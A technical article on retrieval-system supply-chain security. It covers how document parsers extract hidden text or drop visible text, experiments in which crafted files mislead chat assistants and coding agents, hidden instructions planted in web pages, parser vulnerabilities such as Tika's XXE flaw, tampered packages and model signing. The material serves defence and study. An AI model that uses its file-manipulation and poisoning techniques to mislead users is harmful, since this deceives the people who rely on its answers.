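Li examined ten widely used open-source parsers in two ways. The first was static analysis, studying the source code without running it, to find which XML elements a library can read. A simple text search misses most of these elements because the libraries declare an element's name in one place and use it under another name elsewhere. For the PowerPoint library python-pptx, a generic analysis found two elements and Li's found 179.

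The second was dynamic analysis, which shows what a parser outputs. Li put a unique marker string in each place in a document that can hold text, ran all ten parsers, and searched their output for the markers. Li then compared the results with what Office shows by default, such as a slide show without the speaker notes.

At least one parser extracted hidden text from 19 kinds of place (ten in PowerPoint, four in Word and five in Excel). At least one dropped visible text from 12 others (one in PowerPoint, eight in Word and three in Excel). Each cell in the table gives the number of places where the parser extracted hidden text, then the number where it dropped visible text.

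| Parser | PowerPoint | Word | Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Tika | 8 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| markitdown | 9 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Unstructured | 5 / 1 | 1 / 6 | 3 / 3 |
| Docling | 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| python-pptx | 7 / 1 | – | – |
| python-docx | – | 1 / 6 | – |
| docx2python | – | 2 / 4 | – |
| openpyxl | – | – | 4 / 3 |
| pandas | – | – | 3 / 3 |
| calamine | – | – | 3 / 3 |

Of the four parsers that handle all three formats, Tika dropped the least visible text but extracted the most hidden text. Docling extracted the least hidden text but dropped visible text in seven places.

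*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in tests of 13 tools on 21 ways of making an Office file show one thing while a parser outputs another. markitdown output the planted text in 17 of the 21 cases. python-docx did so in only one of the eight Word cases, partly because it reads so little of the file. In Li's tests, it dropped headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

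Parsers can also produce different output from text they all extract. Of the seven spreadsheet parsers in Li's study, only Tika output $1,000 for the budget cell. But when Liu and colleagues tested a format that displayed fixed text in place of the stored number, Tika returned the number. One correct result therefore doesn't show that a parser handles every format. Li also tested reading order, using a slide with two rows of boxes, A and B above C and D, and the right-hand boxes raised slightly. Docling output A B C D, markitdown and Unstructured output B A D C, and python-pptx and Tika output C A D B.

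These errors can happen without an attacker. In a sample of 2,229 real files from public collections, Li found that 7% of spreadsheets had number formats that materially changed a value, 56% of Word documents had footers and 71% of presentations had speaker notes. A filter that rejected every file with such features would reject most of an ordinary company's documents.

### PDFs and document loaders

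PDFs cause similar problems for a different reason. A PDF stores character codes, and a font determines which shape to draw for each code. Parsers look up the letter for each code in a separate table. If the font draws an R for a code that the table lists as A, people see R and the parser outputs A. The page contains no hidden text for a filter to remove.

In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) collected 25 such gaps between the page and the extracted text and tested 16 PDF tools. These are the results for the six tools that mainly supply text to other software.

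| PDF parser | Gaps that changed its output, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| PyPDF | 20 |
| Docling | 18 |
| PDFMiner | 17 |
| Unstructured | 17 |
| OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| LlamaParse | 10 |

A parser can have a low number without reading the page correctly. OpenDataLoader and LlamaParse lost the text or failed on several of the font cases, and Liu and Ming did not count those failures as gaps.

RAG software usually calls a parser through a document loader, a component that opens a file and passes on its text. Liu and Ming gave a page that shows the letters ABC to seven PDF loaders from LangChain, a popular framework for building RAG software. Three loaders returned ABC, one returned CAB, two returned the internal names of the letter shapes, and one returned nothing. Changing the loader can therefore change the text that enters the index, even if the files and the framework stay the same.

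An earlier study, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 attack techniques on five popular loaders, using Word files, PDFs and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. Some techniques add text that people can't see, and others disguise visible text. The code published with the study, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, can insert invisible characters into a word or replace its letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. The word looks normal on the page, but a keyword search for it may fail, and the embedding model receives different input.

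Li's study adds attacks that neither hide nor disguise anything, such as those that use number formats or the order of text boxes. Castagnaro and colleagues' figure of 74.4% depends on which techniques and loaders they combined, so it can't be compared directly with Li's counts. Both studies found failures in widely used software using its ordinary functions, without a compromised parser.

### How often the wrong text led to a wrong answer

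Li built five attacks from these differences and tested them in October 2026 on four chat assistants and four coding agents (programs that can run their own tools on a file). None of the files contained instructions to the language model. Li ran each attack ten times on each system, with an ordinary request such as "Summarize this file", and counted an attack as successful if the response used the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

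| Attack | What people see | What a parser may output | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Hidden claim | No security certification | A false certification | 65% |
| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |
| Omitted footer | A pressure limit of 80 psi | No limit | 58% |
| Reversed order | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |

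At least one attack succeeded against each of the eight systems in all ten trials. Attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials overall, but the rate varied widely between products from the same company. It was 100% for Google's Gemini assistant and 22% for Google's coding agent Antigravity, and 80% for Anthropic's Claude assistant and 24% for Claude Code. Antigravity and Claude Code often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, which let them detect, for example, that a cell stored one number and displayed another.

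A language model in an ordinary RAG system cannot do this, because it receives passages from the index instead of the original file. The systems that relied on extracted text are therefore a better guide to RAG. Li's test of Notion, an application for storing and searching documents, supports this. Two of the models available in Notion answered from the extracted text alone, and all five attacks misled them every time. A third, Grok 4.6, also processed images of the pages and resisted every attack.

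The overall rate is weak evidence of how often this happens with real documents, since Li used only a few files per attack and repeated them. For the omitted footer, a summary might also leave out the limit simply because it is short. Li addressed that objection in a more controlled experiment, giving GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only extracted text and asking a direct question, such as the maximum safe pressure. In the four attacks tested this way, all three models gave the wrong answer every time with markitdown's text and the right answer every time with text from a clean document. Claude Opus 5.5 even checked the inflated budget total against the individual items, but the sum matched because the parser had inflated those too.

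### How Prism reconstructs what people see

Li's proposed defence, Prism, replaces the parser with one that follows Office's display rules. Its main part computes the visible text C(f) of a file f in five steps:

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

The innermost function, `atoms`, collects every piece of text and every cell value. Then `visible` removes what Office hides, `display` applies the number formats, `order` arranges the pieces, and `serialize` joins them into plain text. For the budget cell, `atoms` collects 1,000,000, `visible` keeps it because the cell is not hidden, and `display` turns it into $1,000.

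These steps cannot resolve every case, because the file does not fully determine where some text boxes will appear on the page. For those cases, Prism has a slower second stage that renders the document as images in both LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look. A vision model then transcribes both sets of images, and Prism reports the passage as ambiguous if the transcriptions differ.

Prism recovered the visible text in all five attacks. Li also made 28 new documents, seven for each of the four attacks that Prism's first part handles, with different values, wording and hiding places. Three language models gave wrong answers in all 84 trials when given the ordinary parser's text and in none of the 84 when given Prism's. This shows that Prism does not depend on the wording of the original attacks, but the new documents used the same four mechanisms. In a test on 26 slide layouts, Prism's slower part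 found the correct order for all 14 that had only one correct order.

The first part takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, and the second takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations would need the second part. If Prism processed files one at a time, 1,000 Word documents would take about 42 minutes and 1,000 presentations about 3.3 hours. That is slow for someone waiting for a chatbot, but acceptable for an index that a team builds overnight.

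Prism's first part does not yet cover the text in Excel charts, the headers that Excel prints, or the contents of PowerPoint files. It also kept a line of text in a 0.5-point font, too small for people to see, and Li has not tested whether the image-reading part would leave such text out.

Prism can also run alongside an existing parser and report differences. In this mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), some of which did contain text outside the visible slide. To avoid more false alarms, it ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it can miss a reversed clause on a slide.

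A team may want to search text that people don't see by default. Speaker notes, for example, often contain the explanation that a slide lacks, so dropping them would make the index less useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that parsers record where each piece of text came from. A system could then index the notes but label them, so that the language model would not treat them as part of the slide.

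For web pages, simpler cleaning helps. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) put instructions to the language model in 6,200 test pages. Removing hidden page elements before indexing cut the share of instructions the model obeyed from 24.9% to 13.1%. The share fell to 4.7% when they also normalised unusual characters and required the model to cite its sources. Such cleaning would not correct a misread number format, because the wrong value appears in the text as an ordinary number.

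### What a malicious parser could do

None of these studies tests a deliberately malicious parser. Li's attacker, for example, controls only the file. The danger from a swapped or tampered parser is therefore an inference, but the results support it. If legitimate parsers already produce different text from the same file, and language models accept that text, then a malicious parser could add, drop or reorder text in every document, and the embedding model would index the result.

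Suppose the shop's parser changes "30 days" to "90 days" whenever it reads the returns policy. The altered passage is still about returns, so it still ranks first for the customer's question, and a test of search quality would not detect the change. BM25 and the reranker use the same altered text, and embedding the corpus again with a trusted model would not correct it. Someone would have to compare the extracted text with the original PDF to find the error.

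Such a parser would also give an attacker access to collections that are otherwise hard to reach, such as a law firm's own contracts. It could even insert the passages that a backdoored retriever is designed to respond to.

A few libraries would be especially attractive targets. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues traced the default Office parsers of sixteen popular open-source projects. They list nine that use openpyxl for spreadsheets, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and Dify. A team comparing these nine may believe it is choosing between independent parsers when all of them read spreadsheets with the same library.

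People can read a parser's source code, unlike a model's weights, which would make it harder for an attacker to hide a change. A parser that altered every document would probably attract attention quickly, but a change limited to one company's name or one type of contract would be harder to notice. Parsers that use neural networks to recognise page layout also contain weights that nobody can read, so code review would not cover everything they do.

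### Comparing two versions before re-indexing

Even an honest update can change the text a parser extracts. Liu and colleagues found that version 3.8.3 of the document converter pandoc ignored a text box placed outside the page, while version 3.10 extracted it. Version pinning prevents such a change from arriving unnoticed. When the team wants to update, it can run a fixed set of files through both versions and compare the output before re-indexing anything.

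The set should include small files made for the purpose, each with a known correct result.

| Test file | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that shows amounts in thousands | The parser outputs stored values |
| Spreadsheet with a hidden row | The parser extracts hidden text |
| Word document with a limit in the footer | The parser drops visible text |
| Slide with two rows of text boxes | The parser changes the reading order |
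| PDF whose letter table disagrees with its font | The parser outputs letters that are not on the page |

It should also include the team's own documents, because nobody can anticipate every fault. If an update changes 1% of documents, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If it changes one document in 10,000, the chance is only about 3%.

Parsing is fast enough that many teams can compare the whole corpus instead. At markitdown's speed of 63 milliseconds per document, 100,000 documents take about an hour and 45 minutes. The team can then index exactly the text it compared, so a malicious parser that produced correct text during the test and altered text afterwards would not affect the index.

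The comparison should flag every difference except those in spaces and line breaks. An overall similarity score could miss the change from "authorized" to "unauthorized", which adds only two letters. A good update may change the parsed text of thousands of documents, so reviewers could start with altered numbers, negations and names, then examine a sample of the rest.

Parser settings have to match those used in production because they can change which content the parser returns. Liu and colleagues found that pandoc drops link addresses from plain-text output but keeps them in Markdown. openpyxl ignores a value underneath merged cells in its normal mode but returns it in the mode for large files. The index manifest should therefore record these settings along with the parser's version.

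Comparing two versions of a parser can't reveal a fault that both share, and a team choosing its first parser has no earlier version to compare. The team could compare two unrelated parsers, but even uncompromised parsers disagree so often that it would have to sort through many harmless differences. Running text recognition on images of the pages is a more independent check. Liu and Ming measured more than 20 seconds per PDF for it, so it suits a sample or the most important documents.

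The fixed files also help with a hosted parsing service, whose software the customer cannot pin or inspect. Liu and Ming built a four-page PDF that produced different text in each of the 16 tools they tested. A customer who sends such a file to the service every day and compares the results would notice many changes of parser, but could not identify the exact software from them.

New documents still need checking after an update, because a malicious parser could activate only on a particular date or for a particular customer. The team can keep the old version on a separate machine and run a random sample of new documents through both versions.

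## Parsing software with a flaw or a tampered release: Apache Tika and Ultralytics

Parsers open files from strangers, so a flaw in one can do more harm than garbling a table. Apache Tika, one of the parsers that Li tested, is open-source software that reads almost any type of file. In December 2025, its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-66516, rated 10 out of 10 for severity. A specially made PDF could cause Tika to read other files on the server or contact addresses that only the server can reach.

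Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* lists search indexes and document pipelines among Tika's main uses, with Solr and Elasticsearch as examples. Some teams therefore probably run Tika only because it came with their search software.

### How a form in a PDF could fetch other files

The flaw involved XFA, a type of PDF form stored as XML. An XML document can define entities, which are abbreviations that the reading software replaces with longer text. An external entity points to a file path or web address, and the software is supposed to fetch the text from there. This feature was meant for documents split across several files, but it is dangerous when a document comes from a stranger, who can then choose what the server fetches.

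With Tika, an attack would have gone roughly like this:

1. Someone uploads a PDF containing a form whose XML defines an external entity.
2. Tika finds the form and reads its XML.
3. The XML reader follows the path or address in the definition, using the server's own access rights.
4. The fetched text takes the place of the abbreviation.

If Tika included the fetched text in its output, the text would end up in the index, and the attacker might be able to read a password file by asking the chatbot about it. The request in the third step can also do harm by itself, since some internal services trust any request from inside the network. SecurityWeek's *Critical Apache Tika Vulnerability Leads to XXE Injection* also lists crashes and remote code execution, but as typical consequences of this kind of flaw, without demonstrating them on Tika.

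The score of 10 assumes that an attacker can reach the parser over a network without an account. This is true of a help desk that accepts customers' attachments, but less so of a law firm that indexes only its own contracts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated exploitation as "poc" in the flaw's public record, MITRE's *Apache Tika core, Apache Tika parsers, Apache Tika PDF parser module* (2025). The rating means a proof of concept existed, but CISA knew of no real attacks.

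Docling, another parser, has had similar problems. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Docling package* describes a flaw in versions up to 2.61.0 that let entities refer to other entities without limit. If each of nine entity definitions repeats the previous one ten times, a single word expands into a billion copies and the server runs out of memory. Another flaw let a LaTeX document pull private files from the server into the converted text.

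### The first notice named only one of the packages

Apache had already disclosed the same flaw in August 2025 as CVE-2025-54988, with a severity score of 8.4. That notice named the PDF module, where a hostile file enters, but the faulty code and its fix were in tika-core, the package that all of Tika's parsers share. According to *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), anyone who upgraded the PDF module but left tika-core below 3.2.2 was still vulnerable. The December notice corrected the list of affected packages.

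| Package | Affected versions | First corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| tika-core | 1.13 to 3.2.1 | 3.2.2 |
| tika-parser-pdf-module | 2.0.0 to 3.2.1 | 3.2.2 |
| tika-parsers | 1.13 to 1.28.5 | 2.0.0 |

In the last row, tika-parsers stops being affected at version 2 because Apache moved the PDF parser out of that package. But a team that upgraded all of Tika from 1.28.5 to 2.0.0 would still have had a vulnerable tika-core.

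With an ordinary project file, a developer can follow the August notice exactly and still leave the repair incomplete. Suppose the shop's upload service lists both Tika packages at version 3.2.1. In August, a developer reads the notice and raises the PDF module to 3.2.2. The Java build tool Maven leaves tika-core at 3.2.1 because the project file specifies that version. A scanner that checks only for the issue in the August notice would report the problem as fixed.

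The pin kept tika-core from changing, as intended, and the file's hash was correct because Apache had published that exact file. A team that pins versions therefore also needs a routine for learning about flaws in them, including in packages it did not pick itself.

### Four tampered releases of Ultralytics

Tika's flaw was a mistake by its developers, but in December 2024 an attacker put malicious code into Ultralytics, a Python package for the YOLO family of image-recognition models. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, date the attack to 4–7 December and report that the malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours. The packages installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. A developer who noticed it warned other users in a GitHub thread, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model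 compromised in supply chain attack*.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four affected versions: 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. The attacker published them in two different ways.

The attacker used the project's own build process to publish the first tampered releases. Ultralytics built its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on GitHub's servers and can save time by caching files for the next run. The attacker tampered with this cache, so the official process built and published packages containing malicious code. Reviewing the project's source code would probably not have revealed the tampering.

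The attacker published the later releases using an API token, a password-like string that lets its holder upload packages. The project had already switched to Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives a named build process upload credentials that expire quickly. But nobody had revoked the old token, and the build process could still read it.

It is unclear whether any document-layout parser depended on Ultralytics at the time, and PyPI's analysis does not mention one, so the compromise should not be counted as a known attack on document parsing. Such a dependency is plausible, because a layout parser has to find tables and headings in page images, which is the kind of task YOLO models perform.

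### What the build attestations showed

A build attestation is a signed statement, published alongside a package, that records which repository and build process produced it. The first malicious Ultralytics releases had valid attestations, so investigators could rule out a stolen upload token and conclude that the code had entered either through the repository or during the build. The attestations would not have warned users, because they correctly stated that the package came from Ultralytics.

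The later releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. An installer that checked for attestations from this project could have refused those releases. PyPI described such a check as something for tools to adopt in future.

Socket reports that Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the attestation system, responded that the attestations were valid and blamed the project's build process. Woodruff's account fits the evidence better, because an attestation identifies the process that built a package, and here that process used a poisoned cache.

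### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Better-documented attacks followed in 2026 against LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a single interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The malware stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM isn't a parser, but a team using hosted models may install it alongside its search system.

On 24 March, an attacker used a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process, to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes. The shorter figure is hard to believe because it would mean about 3,000 downloads a minute, and the package's usual total is around 1,700 a minute.

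LiteLLM's official process built and signed the malicious release, version 1.107.0, on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a key that an employee accidentally published in May. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, the attacker used it to obtain a GitHub token with control over all the company's repositories, then took tokens from two more engineers.

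LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve releases. That week it had relaxed the rule to ship updates faster, so any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

The release stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, based on the times in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026). The Docker tags "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to the malicious build for about two and a half hours, so even users who requested the stable version received it. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

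Comparing the package with its public source code would have exposed this release. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, did so file by file and found a build instruction that appeared in no public commit. The comparison also showed four harmless edits that LiteLLM's legitimate releases contain too, so an automatic check requiring an exact match would have rejected those releases as well.

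In November, OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reported another case, in which two malicious versions came from the account that normally publishes Microsoft's package.

### Which measure would have stopped which case

Most of the usual defences would have worked against either Tika's flaw or the tampered Ultralytics releases, but hardly any against both.

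| Measure | Tika's flaw | Tampered Ultralytics releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | No, and it keeps the flawed version in use | Yes, if the team made it before the attack |
| Waiting three days before adopting a release | No | Very probably |
| Requiring a build attestation | No, the flawed releases were genuine | Only the later ones |
| Dependency inventory | Fully only after the December notice | No, but it shows who installed them |
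| Isolated parser without network access | It would have blocked most of the harm | Partly |

### Lockfiles

A lockfile lists every package that a program needs, including the packages its packages need, with an exact version and hash for each. In the format that Python's installer pip reads, an entry looks like this:

`example-parser==2.4.1 --hash=sha256:<64 characters>`

If the downloaded file's hash differs from the expected one, pip does not install it. A team that had locked an earlier version of Ultralytics would have kept receiving that version throughout the attack.

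The common command `pip freeze` records versions but no hashes, so PyPI does not count its output as a lockfile. A version number alone does not fix which files belong to a release, because a release can have several files, such as one per operating system, and PyPI used to let publishers add files to a release of any age. Someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old version that many teams had pinned by number. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases older than 14 days, according to a post by its security developer Seth Larson, quoted in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no attacker who had used this gap.

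The March attack gives an idea of how common unpinned installs are. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions got about 780 a minute, 46% of that rate. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest version. Like the hub's download figures, this counts requests rather than users, so the share of teams that don't pin versions may be quite different.

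Some victims did not install LiteLLM directly. The LiteLLM team warned that it could have arrived as an unpinned dependency of another package, such as a framework for building AI agents. LiteLLM's own Docker image was not affected in March because its dependencies were pinned.

A lockfile protects a team only between updates. If someone had updated the shop's lockfile during one of these attacks, it would have pinned the malicious version.

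### Waiting before adopting a release

Teams can reduce that risk by ignoring releases that are only a few days old, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. In uv, another Python installer, it takes one line:

`exclude-newer = "P3D"`

"P3D" means three days. Each of the three malicious LiteLLM versions stayed on PyPI for less than three hours, so even a one-day delay would have kept them out. A three-day delay would very probably have kept out the malicious Ultralytics releases too, since that attack lasted from 4 to 7 December.

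If everyone waited to install new releases, though, detecting malware would depend more on the researchers who scan them. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users in March, and some may have come from people who had just installed the malware. Researchers are good at spotting programs that steal passwords, but a parser that altered one company's contracts might pass their scans and remain undetected for longer than any reasonable delay.

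A delay can also hold back an urgent fix. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default, which seems the right compromise. A three-day delay would have mattered little in Tika's case, because teams that had upgraded only the PDF module stayed exposed from August until at least December.

### Dependency inventories

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components and their versions. A scanner compares it with published advisories. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) covers tika-core from version 1.13 up to, but not including, 3.2.2. After the December notice, a team with a complete inventory could find every affected copy in minutes, even one inside a search server.

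Python's lockfiles don't provide a complete inventory because they leave out programs that belong to the operating system, such as Ghostscript, which converts PDFs and related formats. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) explains that image libraries such as Pillow and ImageMagick pass certain files to Ghostscript, so even making a thumbnail can start it. Ghostscript's developers fixed a serious flaw on 8 September 2026. Updating the server's operating system installs the fix there, but a container image may carry its own copy of Ghostscript, which stays vulnerable until someone rebuilds the image. The inventory therefore has to cover each container separately.

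For a tampered release, an inventory is mainly useful afterwards. A team that keeps old inventories can check whether it ever installed one of the four Ultralytics versions, and on which machines. In the LiteLLM and Microsoft cases, a team could have used the same check to work out which passwords to replace.

### Running the parser in isolation

A parser only has to read one file and return text, so a team can remove nearly all of its other access.

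1. The upload service copies each file into a fresh container that holds the parser and any models it needs.
2. The container has no passwords and no network connection, and the operating system limits its memory and running time.
3. The parser writes out the text, and the service deletes the container.
4. A separate process splits and embeds the text.

With this arrangement, a hostile PDF could still have exploited Tika's flaw, but it could have reached only the parser's own files and the PDF itself, and a request to an internal address would have failed. The memory limit would also contain Docling's runaway entity expansion, so only one document would fail. This arrangement is the only measure in the table that would have protected a team before anyone knew about Tika's flaw.

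The limits have to come from outside the parser. Ghostscript has a mode called SAFER that should stop documents from running commands, but the flaw that its developers fixed in September let a document switch this mode off. The security company pwn.ai used the flaw to run commands through about ten common applications, in each case with the rights of the low-privilege account that did the conversion. There were no reports of real attacks when the findings appeared in November.

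Parsers that download neural networks can't do so from inside the container, so the team has to put the models there in advance. This also removes a risk in Docling before version 2.91.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2143* describes how an attacker who controlled the source of Docling's text-recognition models could have written files anywhere Docling had permission to write. But the download then happens on the machine that builds the container, so that machine needs an up-to-date Docling, and its access should be limited too.

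An isolated container without a network would have stopped the Ultralytics miner from delivering anything to its owner, although the miner might still have wasted processor time. However, developers install packages on their laptops and build servers first, and those machines have both network access and valuable passwords. LiteLLM's October release and the Microsoft package both ran their hostile code whenever Python started, even if nobody used the package. New packages, like new models, therefore need a first test on a machine without credentials.

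Client software such as LiteLLM can't work offline because it has to contact model providers. A firewall can restrict it to those providers' addresses, which would probably have stopped the October malware from sending stolen data to its own domain.

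## Signed models and provenance records

Package registries such as PyPI already publish signed evidence of where a release came from. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a comparable standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, sees the benefit of signing for a team that already pins exact commits as being able to check whether it pinned the right files in the first place. A signature helps by showing who approved them.

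### From a folder of files to a signature

OMS treats a model as a folder and signs the whole folder at once.

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate small file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
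5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.

With H as the hash function, the publisher computes

M = {(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))}

σ = Sign(private key, M)

The user accepts the model only if the signature σ is valid for the manifest M under the public key, every file's hash matches its entry in M, and the public key belongs to the expected publisher.

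*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that some publishers sign only the weights, which leaves templates and other small files open to tampering. For an embedding model, an attacker could then change config.json to point to malicious Python code.

A publisher can sign with a long-lived private key, but then has to protect it for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and the signing program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and is valid for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest and deletes the private key. Users may check the signature years later, so they need a timestamp or an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, as evidence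 that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a failure of this design in which an attacker with one stolen login token could keep signing long after the certificate had expired. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on 22 November, the day they learned of it, but users have to update the software they use to check signatures.

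The log also helps publishers, because nobody can delete entries from it. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* recommends that they watch the log for their own identity, because an entry they don't recognise may mean somebody else is signing in their name.

### One altered file out of three

Suppose Northstar, the fictional publisher, signs an embedding model with three files. Real hashes have 64 characters, shortened here to four.

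| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file the shop receives |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1e | 4b1e |
| tokenizer.json | 91c7 | 91c7 |
| model.safetensors | d02a | 7f35 |

An intruder at the hub has replaced the weights with a version that promotes a chosen document. The third hash does not match, so the shop's program refuses to load the model. The intruder can try to get around this check in several ways.

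| What the intruder does | What the check reports |
|---|---|
| Writes 7f35 into the manifest | Failure, because the signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Signs the new manifest with another account | Failure, but only if the shop requires Northstar's identity |
| Deletes the signature | Failure, but only if the shop refuses unsigned models |
| Puts back an older, faulty version that Northstar signed | Success |
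| Steals Northstar's login and signs with it | Success, though the log gains an entry that Northstar could notice |

The second row shows why the shop has to know in advance which signer to expect. The intruder's signature is mathematically valid, so a program that checked only for a valid signature would accept the model. The OMS command therefore takes the expected identity and the login service that confirms it as inputs. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models specify an IBM email address and IBM's own login service.

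The shop should get this information from the publisher's website, not from the model's repository, and store it with its own code. The same applies to certificates. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the company's certificate from NGC, the catalogue that also supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace both, so it is safer to download the certificate once and keep it.

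*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) discusses the third and fourth rows. Kliukovkin designed a signature check for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers. In strict mode, a model does not start if its signature is missing or the program cannot check it. A milder mode only prints a warning, which Kliukovkin considers useful during a migration but no protection against an attacker.

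The older signed version is harder to block because it is genuine. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates, prevents such rollbacks by giving different keys different powers. As Nesbitt explains, offline keys approve the files, and the one key that has to stay online can only issue short-lived confirmations that the current list of files is still valid. The list's version number can only rise, so a user's program rejects an older list. If an attacker keeps sending the same old list, its confirmation eventually expires. Kliukovkin's design has no such mechanism yet, though it checks the model's name and, where available, its version. Pinning the commit would also block the older version.

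### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue. Its serving software, NIM, automatically compares checksums of the downloaded files, which detects damaged downloads. Checking the signature is a separate six-step procedure, from finding the right version to running the verification command. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and users have to install a program and run a command to verify them. Red Hat distributes signed container images of Granite models, which users also verify by hand.

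OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype Google tested on Kaggle, in which the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and later shows whether the signature is valid. Model authors don't have to learn anything new, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the cryptography. But a thief who uploads with a stolen password also gets a valid signature, and users have to trust the hub.

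If a hub's signatures contain only an account name, a stranger who registers an abandoned name could sign as the previous owner. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the JavaScript registry npm had a similar problem because it tied publishing rights to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. A hub that signs models should include in each signature an account ID that it never reuses.

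The available figure for Hugging Face comes from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), which found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Those signatures used GPG, an older system, and OMS did not exist yet, so the figure is weak evidence of how common signing is in 2026.

It is unclear how many leading embedding models are signed. NVIDIA's policy should cover its own models, but the catalogue page for its *Nemotron 3 Embed 1B* container does not mention a signature. A team that uses bge-m3 or all-MiniLM-L6-v2 should look in the repository for a signature file, often called model.sig, before building a verification procedure around it. The team should also assume that the library that loads the model will not check the signature. IBM and NVIDIA both direct users to a separate program for this, and Kliukovkin says checking at serving time is still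 manual. A Kubernetes add-on can verify models before selected programs start, but an operator has to install it and mark those programs.

The time the check takes is not a good reason to skip it. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140-gigabyte model added less than 0.1% to the download time if the program hashed the data as it arrived. Hashing in a second pass added 53%, because the program had to read everything from the disk again. At 2 gigabytes, about the size of bge-m3, the second pass took roughly two extra seconds, although Kliukovkin considers those short runs too noisy for firm conclusions. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), however, calls signing and verifying on ordinary processors at every stage of a model's life impractical.

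### What a provenance record should contain

A signature identifies who approved a model but not how they made it. Three kinds of record can supply some of that information.

SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for software inventories, and both now have extensions for AI. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) says these can describe components including models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. Such an inventory is often called an AI bill of materials. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that it covers what a system contains, but not the process that produced the system.

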